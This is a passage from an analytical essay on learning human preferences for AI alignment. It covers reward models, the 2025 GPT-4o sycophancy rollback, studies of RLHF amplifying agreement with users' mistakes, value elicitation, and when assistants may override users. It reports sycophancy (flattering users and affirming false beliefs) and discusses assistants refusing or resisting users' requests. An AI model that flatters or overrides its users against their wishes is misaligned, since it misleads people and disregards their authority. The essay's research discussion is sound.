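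People still judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. Developers could add such assumptions to a model. If they knew from other research that flattery biases raters by 0.9, they could subtract that from the gap of 0.4 and conclude that the plain answer was better by 0.5. Owain Evans and colleagues have used a similar approach for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, by inferring the bias and the person's preferences together.

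Developers could also study people's errors on tasks where the goal is known, such as winning a game of chess, and assume that people make similar errors elsewhere. Or they could give more weight to a rater's choice after she has checked the facts than to her first reaction. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a model with a list of known biases will lead to false conclusions if the list omits an important one.

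### Agreement and flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide how to interpret its users' approval. An update had made GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users and affirm their views even when it shouldn't. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

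The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the small number of users who had tried the new version seemed to like it. It later said this was the wrong decision.

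In a passage reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may be pleased with an answer today and regret next month that she followed it. OpenAI's explanation is an early one and comes from the company itself. The company also made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, so we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

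Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) tested the mechanism under more controlled conditions. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average.

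The corrections therefore scored higher on most questions. But on the minority where agreeing answers score higher, training can make a model agree with users' mistakes more often. If a model originally agrees with a user's mistake 30 per cent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction, training with a λ of 1 raises its rate of agreement to 41 per cent. With a λ of 0.25, the rate rises to 76 per cent. If the corrections scored higher, the same training would make agreement rarer. A model that never agreed with the mistake before training would have no agreeing answers for training to favour.

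Shapira and colleagues checked this prediction by generating several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less often on the others. They also found that a model trained on human feedback was more sycophantic than a corresponding model without that final stage of training.

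These were tests of reward models, so they don't show directly why a person would vote for a false answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may choose whatever seems kinder to the user, even if they don't share her mistake. They cite a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that people's votes favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also share the mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. If so, the bias should be strongest when the user also judges the answer, as ChatGPT's users do when they click thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues present this prediction as a conjecture, which could be tested by comparing users' votes with independent raters' votes.

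They also propose subtracting points from answers that agree with a false belief. This would require a reliable way to detect such answers, and the votes could not justify the penalty, since its purpose is to overrule them. The penalty would be a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. OpenAI also made such an assumption when it decided that the users who approved of the new GPT-4o were not getting what was good for them.

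### Models in place of raters

Developers sometimes use a language model as the rater, which is cheaper than paying people, but the model may be a poor guide to what people would choose. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares language models with the human participants in earlier experiments on business decisions. The models reproduced many of the participants' biases, but their decisions were, on average, closer to optimal.

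A forecasting experiment suggests that models are not simply too rational. The researchers measured how strongly people and models reacted to each new result. The ideal score was 0 in a stable environment, where people scored 0.59, and 0.94 in an unstable one, where people scored 0.89. The models reacted less than people in both, which brought them closer to the ideal in the stable environment but further from it in the unstable one. The models included GPT-4, which is now old, so newer ones may behave differently.

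*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason at length before answering tend to maximise expected gains in their own choices. That doesn't prove that they expect people to do the same. But developers who used these models in place of human raters, without checking that the two choose alike, could train a reward model on choices more orderly than any real group of raters would make. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that models acting as judges relied on superficial cues when researchers tested whether they would notice a swapped preference.

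### How common these assumptions are

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on making AI systems act according to human values. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82 per cent used preferences in place of values. Only 9 per cent based values on principles instead. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87 per cent of the papers, and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they meant.

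The sample probably makes these views look more common than they are across the field. Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers and collected work that cited them, giving priority to the most-cited papers. Three of the original four have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so papers that build on them are likely to use preferences. The sample runs from 2016 to 2024 and misses the most recent work.

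The annotators also disagreed about many of the papers. Smart and colleagues put their average agreement at around 85 per cent, but the figures they list for individual questions average about 70 per cent. Agreement was only 51 per cent on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, and 53 per cent on whether it described values in their social setting. It was higher for the two main findings, at 86 per cent on preferences and 84 per cent on utility maximisation. Even those figures are less impressive than they look, because two annotators who answered "yes" at random 87 per cent of the time would agree on about 77 per cent of papers.

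Smart and colleagues argue that researchers who use these methods commit themselves to a view of human values as individual, unchanging and measurable on a single scale. This claim is harder to establish than the counts, since someone can use a formula because it works without believing that it describes people.

### A summary of votes

An engineer could defend the Bradley-Terry formula on those grounds. For a single pair of answers, the gap between their scores only restates the share of the vote each received. It need not imply that raters have utilities in their heads or make random errors when they consult them. This defence is much like the case for "mindless" economics, which holds that a theory about choices should be judged only by the choices people make. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of the argument. They say that if a rater chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, developers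 can reasonably treat that as a weak preference and train on it.

The defence works well for predicting how similar raters would vote on similar answers under similar conditions. But with more than two answers, the formula can misrepresent even the votes. Suppose three raters rank three answers as follows:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | A | B | C |
| Second rater | B | C | A |
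| Third rater | C | A | B |

Each rater has a consistent ranking, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce these results. The formula fits them best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts a tie in every pair.

An engineer could use a more flexible model, perhaps with separate scores for different raters or an allowance for how careful each rater is. That would help with the three rankings, and it could keep the 20 people who rejected the joke from being hidden by an average. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that it would be enough, because inconsistent votes can have different causes that need different remedies. Developers can learn nothing from a rater who has no opinion about a greeting, but a rater whose opinion depends on the wording may have told them something useful about each version.

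The defence becomes weaker when developers train a system on the scores. Past votes describe answers that raters have seen, while training searches for answers that score even higher, including kinds that no rater has judged. Leo Gao and colleagues studied this in 2022, using a larger reward model to stand in for the true standard. As training continued, the score used in training kept rising after the score given by the larger model had begun to fall. In such cases, developers need a reason beyond past votes to think that people would also like the new answers.

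It fails completely when a company uses the scores to claim that its system serves people's interests or shares their values. The company can report that 72 per cent of raters chose the joke about the air crash without a theory of why they did. To conclude that people want the joke told, it would have to explain why the preferences of the 80 count as a reason to tell it and the objections of the 20 do not count as a reason to stay silent.

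## Alternatives to learning a single ranking

When developers pool votes into one score, they lose the information that 20 raters rejected the joke about the air crash on principle. They could keep that information by modelling in more detail how raters choose, or by asking raters for their values as well as their votes. A more radical proposal is to stop treating preferences as the target and instead train systems to follow norms that the people affected have agreed on.

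### Better models of the chooser

The Boltzmann model treats people's mistakes as random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a theory called resource rationality, in which many apparent mistakes come from making sensible use of limited time and attention. An observer who uses this theory knows which errors to expect, so he can sometimes recognise a person's goal from a failed attempt to reach it. He also has a reason to trust a person's choices more when she has thought about them for longer.

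Suppose raters choose a flattering answer 60 per cent of the time when they decide within ten seconds, but only 45 per cent when they take two minutes. The gap in scores changes from 0.4 in favour of flattery to 0.2 against it. Developers who accept the theory would train on the second figure, but that relies on a normative assumption that could be wrong. People who had to give reasons for liking a poster before choosing one were later less satisfied with their choice. It is also unclear whether a smoker gives in to a craving because he lacks time to think.

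Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, builds loss aversion into its model of choice. Say a woman asks an assistant about an investment with even chances of gaining £150 and losing £100. On average it gains £25. If she counts losses double, it is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25 to her, and she turns it down. The theory predicts her choice, but the assistant still has to determine whether to respect her dislike of losing or correct it as an error.

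A third approach gives each option several scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model in which a person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, combines the results as far as she can, and then decides. Here are some invented scores for the request for a joke:

| Answer | Humour | Respect for the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Joke about the crash | 9 | 2 |
| Joke about airport queues | 5 | 7 |
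| Polite refusal | 0 | 9 |

If she averages the two scores, the joke about queues wins with 6. If she gives respect strict priority, the refusal wins. If she requires a score of at least 6 for respect and then picks the funniest answer left, the joke about queues wins again. If the crash joke scored 20 for humour, its average would rise to 11, the highest of the three, but the other two methods would still reject it.

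A minimum standard probably fits people with protected values better than strict priority does, because it doesn't require the farmer to avoid every tiny risk to her field.

Developers can already train a separate reward model for each value and change the weights to suit the context, but finding out what the values are is difficult. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that a person may hold many values but fail to recall them all in a single judgement, especially when nobody will hold her to account for it. Suppose a rater always rejects the crash joke when she thinks of the victims' families, and always chooses it when she doesn't. If she thinks of them half the time, her votes look the same as an indifferent rater's.

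Finally, a model can leave some pairs of options unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. A theorist could give each option a range of scores, say 3 to 8 for staying and 4 to 7 for leaving, and count one as better only if its whole range is higher. Because the ranges overlap, the person choosing has no preference, and adding £100 to one option would not create one.

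Gaps in her ranking seem to expose her to a money pump. She might swap staying for leaving, and then leaving for staying with £100 less. She had no preference against either swap, but she is now £100 worse off. She can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. This rule makes her choices depend on past offers, but it weakens the argument that a rational person must have a complete ranking.

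These models differ in whether they can represent someone who refuses to sell at any price:

| Model | What it implies for the farmer's field |
|---|---|
| Limited reasoning | She may refuse by rule of thumb, but a large enough offer is worth thinking about |
| Losses count double | Her price rises from £200,000 to £400,000 |
| Weighted average of several values | She has a price, though it may be very high |
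| Strict priority | She never sells, and must avoid every risk to the field |
| Minimum standard | She never sells, but accepts risks below the limit |
| Ranking with gaps | She might sell or keep it, since neither is better |

### Asking people for principles

A model can use only the information people provide, and a vote provides very little. In constitutional AI, developers write principles that a language model uses to judge which of two answers is better, then train a model on those judgements. In a public version, people submit statements and vote on one another's, and the principles come from the statements with the broadest support.

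Statements that win broad support tend to be vague. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) lists examples from the public process, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Even a sensible principle can leave open what a model should do. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model instructed to be helpful could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving answers.

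Edelman and colleagues conclude that unstructured text is no basis for reliable moral reasoning. That seems too strong, because text can include reasons. Under a principle in *SIGMA* (2026), a model should point out risks the user may have missed and then respect her choice, because she must live with the consequences. That reason helps with new cases. It supports deferring to a woman who wants to try a risky diet, but gives much less support for helping her put her child on it. A reader can see this without a formal theory of values, though developers would still have to check that the model applies the reason consistently.

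### Interviewing people about their values

Klingefjord and colleagues developed a more structured method, moral graph elicitation. They define values as criteria for choosing that matter to people beyond just getting the choice made. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion is a value.

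The method works as follows:

1. A participant picks a difficult question that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion.
2. A chatbot interviews the participant about what she would pay attention to in answering. If she replies with a slogan, it asks what good the slogan protects, or when she has acted on it herself.
3. The chatbot summarises her criteria on a "values card", which she can edit.
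4. A language model writes stories about people who move from one participant's value to another's. Other participants say whether the person in each story became wiser.
5. If a majority agree that she did, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. They then rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm that gives more credit for an arrow from a value that itself ranks highly.

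Suppose participants judge that showing the girl several viewpoints is wiser than telling her what to do, and that helping her put her own view into words is wiser still. Each of the two wiser values has one arrow pointing to it, so counting arrows would produce a tie. PageRank ranks helping her put her view into words first, because the arrow to it comes from a value that was already judged an improvement. The graph resembles Sen's ranking of rankings because people judge the standards they use to choose.

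Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 people representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes. Their answers produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, and 89 per cent of participants thought their own value was in a fair position. However, they saw only their own value and two of its neighbours before judging this, so the figure doesn't show that they thought the whole graph was fair.

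The method also seemed to favour values held by people with relevant experience. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This result concerns one value on one question, and 100 arrows give each value little more than two connections on average, so a few judgements could change the order.

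A bigger worry is that GPT-4 wrote the stories under instructions to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by showing other participants a story in which the character moves the opposite way. The interviews may also alter what they are meant to measure. According to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards a personal focus.

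The format may also hide some disagreement. Edelman and colleagues describe participants who first wanted the chatbot to tell the girl not to have an abortion because of the Bible. After the interview, their criteria included chances for her to consult trusted mentors. People who support abortion rights could readily accept that criterion, but it no longer contains a prohibition. If a participant had a rule against abortion, the interview replaced it with something easier to trade off against other values. However, participants who began with ideological statements were as likely as other participants to say that their final values expressed what they cared about.

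### Thick models of value

Moral graph elicitation is an example of what Edelman and colleagues call thick models of value. These models put conditions on what can count as a value or norm, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say. A preference ranking has no such conditions, so if a man scrolls through social media for three hours, his ranking looks the same whether he is enjoying his friends' company or can't stop.

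Edelman and colleagues suggest four conditions, which a model can combine:

- **Content:** a value must be part of living well. The man's wish to keep up with friends would count, but his wish to see one more post would not.
- **Practice:** a norm must be one that a community actually follows or accepts. A moderating system that learned how people use language might see that some minorities have reclaimed a slur, and stop banning them for using it.
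- **Function:** a value or norm must do the kind of work that values and norms do, such as helping people with different interests to live together.
- **Improvement:** a new value must correct or extend an old one. Respect for the listener might replace both honesty and tact if it explains when each should come first.

The obvious objection is that someone has to decide what living well includes, and a person may sincerely value wealth or fame. Edelman and colleagues reply that measuring preferences also requires a theory of value. Nobody can ask about every pair of options, so a researcher studying whether someone values integrity must already have some idea which choices would reveal it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks preferences are neutral data, but choosing which questions to ask is a smaller intervention than ruling out some of the answers. Edelman and colleagues describe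 the approach as "still mostly theoretical", so there is little evidence yet on how often such a filter would remove something a person really cared about.

### Whether stated values are cheap talk

Economists have long preferred choices to statements as evidence of what people value, because a statement has no consequences for the person making it. People may describe the values they would like to have, and many who told researchers that no benefit could justify a harm later accepted a small chance of that harm. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) measures the difference between people's stated values and their choices. Participants fill in a questionnaire about ten basic values and then choose what to do in about 107 everyday scenarios. The researchers count how often each person's choices express each value and compare the results with the questionnaire. The scenarios are imaginary, though,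 so these choices have no real consequences for the participants either.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that their interviews are harder to fake than a list of values, because someone who has never acted on a value won't know what to look for when applying it. They claim this only for well-meaning participants; a determined campaigner could learn the right answers.

The objection also applies to votes, which are much quicker to collect than interviews but no better evidence of sincerity. A rater gives up nothing by saying she prefers one answer to another, whereas a shopper pays for what she chooses. Developers who want evidence that involves some sacrifice would have to look at what people do afterwards, such as whether they follow the advice and come to regret it.

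### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use both votes and interviews as evidence, but evidence of something other than preferences. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. People construct their preferences from values, reasons and norms.
2. Those preferences change, depend on context and contain gaps, so a system often has no single ranking to satisfy.
3. Raters mostly judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, and don't say what they want for themselves.
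4. People with different values can agree on standards for a particular role more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes.
5. So developers should train each system to meet standards for its role, and the people affected should agree on those standards.

The first step is plausible, since the guest who left the last apple had reasons that a record of her choices would miss. But a preference can have authority even if it comes from something deeper. A patient who refuses an operation has reasons, and her doctor should still respect her decision instead of working out what those reasons really support.

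The second step is true of hard choices and of long relationships with an assistant. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through the interaction itself. If an assistant persuades a user to want only what it does well, it can satisfy her perfectly, and measuring her satisfaction would not reveal that it had changed her preferences. For narrow tasks such as buying groceries, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people usually know how to weigh price against quality and a single score is good enough.

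The third step depends on who gives the feedback. Paid raters with instructions to judge harmlessness are applying a standard. Users who click thumbs-up on a reply that flatters them are much closer to reporting what they like. This difference affects how developers should combine the votes. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, most users say they would enjoy a system that writes copyrighted short stories. Their votes are good evidence that people would enjoy the system, but not that it should write the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, which would also prevent a large majority from outvoting the people with the most to lose.

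The argument depends most on its fourth step, which has the least evidence. Drivers with very different aims accept the same rules of the road, but agreement on a standard for an assistant may be shallower, because people who all want it to be helpful can still disagree about the take-home exam. In the moral graph trial, the researchers had to leave a conflict unresolved only about 4 per cent of the time, but the interviews had already removed many of the statements people were likely to disagree about.

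Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have three replies for cases where people can't agree. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can have its own system. Where it could do serious harm, people have a strong incentive to agree at least on minimal safety standards. And developers can sometimes use norms that people would accept if they negotiated. The first reply works for the joke, since the 20 objectors don't have to see it. The last is riskier because the developers have to decide for themselves what people would accept.

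### Who chooses the norms

A defender of preferences can appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the system's do too, and that everyone agrees about the probabilities. If the system also prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

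U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

On this view, developers don't need to negotiate norms. They only need to measure what people want and add it up.

The theorem doesn't supply the weights, however. Suppose Ann scores a quiet park at 10 and a playground at 0, while Ben scores the park at 0 and the playground at 4. With equal weights, the park wins 10 to 4. But the scale for each person's utility is arbitrary, so Ben's scores multiplied by 5 describe the same preferences, and with those scores the playground wins 20 to 10. Someone has to decide how Ann's wants compare with Ben's. The theorem also assumes complete rankings, so it doesn't apply to people whose preferences have gaps.

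Developers therefore can't avoid value judgements by aggregating preferences, but norms can impose those judgements on users more directly. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that refuses to use gendered language in a draft email because its norms forbid it. The people who chose the norms are then responsible for subjecting the user to a standard she may reject. The paper argues that this could amount to coercion, depending on the circumstances. A user who can easily switch to another assistant is in a better position than one whose employer provides no alternative. Users could be given a vote on the norms, but those who were outvoted would still be subject to norms they had opposed.

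### When a system may override its user

The same worry is stronger when a system, for a user's own good, resists what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to her and doesn't manipulate her values. They also think her values can take priority over her immediate requests, which can lead to paternalism. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues for AI that supports human flourishing. It asks when a system may resist a user's stated preferences and who has the standing to define flourishing, but leaves both questions open.

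Preference-based training has the same problem. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o even though many users approved of it, and anyone who trains a system on what people would want if they were better informed has to decide what counts as better informed. Still, a developer who starts from stated preferences needs a reason for each departure from them, while one who starts from an ideal of the good assistant may override users without noticing.

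*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models for users' well-being, proposes as safeguards that users choose how much an assistant pushes back, see a brief reason linked to their own stated goals whenever it does, and be able to override it. *Position* concedes that this doesn't remove all paternalism. The developer still designs the choices, and many people never change a default setting.

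Letting a user override his own instructions can also defeat the purpose of giving them. Suppose a smoker who has decided to quit tells his assistant on Monday not to help him buy cigarettes. On Tuesday he has a strong craving and asks it to order a packet. If he can override the instruction at once, it does little for him. If the override takes a day to work, the instruction becomes a commitment device, and the assistant can refuse him on Tuesday on his own authority instead of the developer's. He may still have misjudged on Monday what he could bear, so the delay needs to be one he chose himself and knows how to end.
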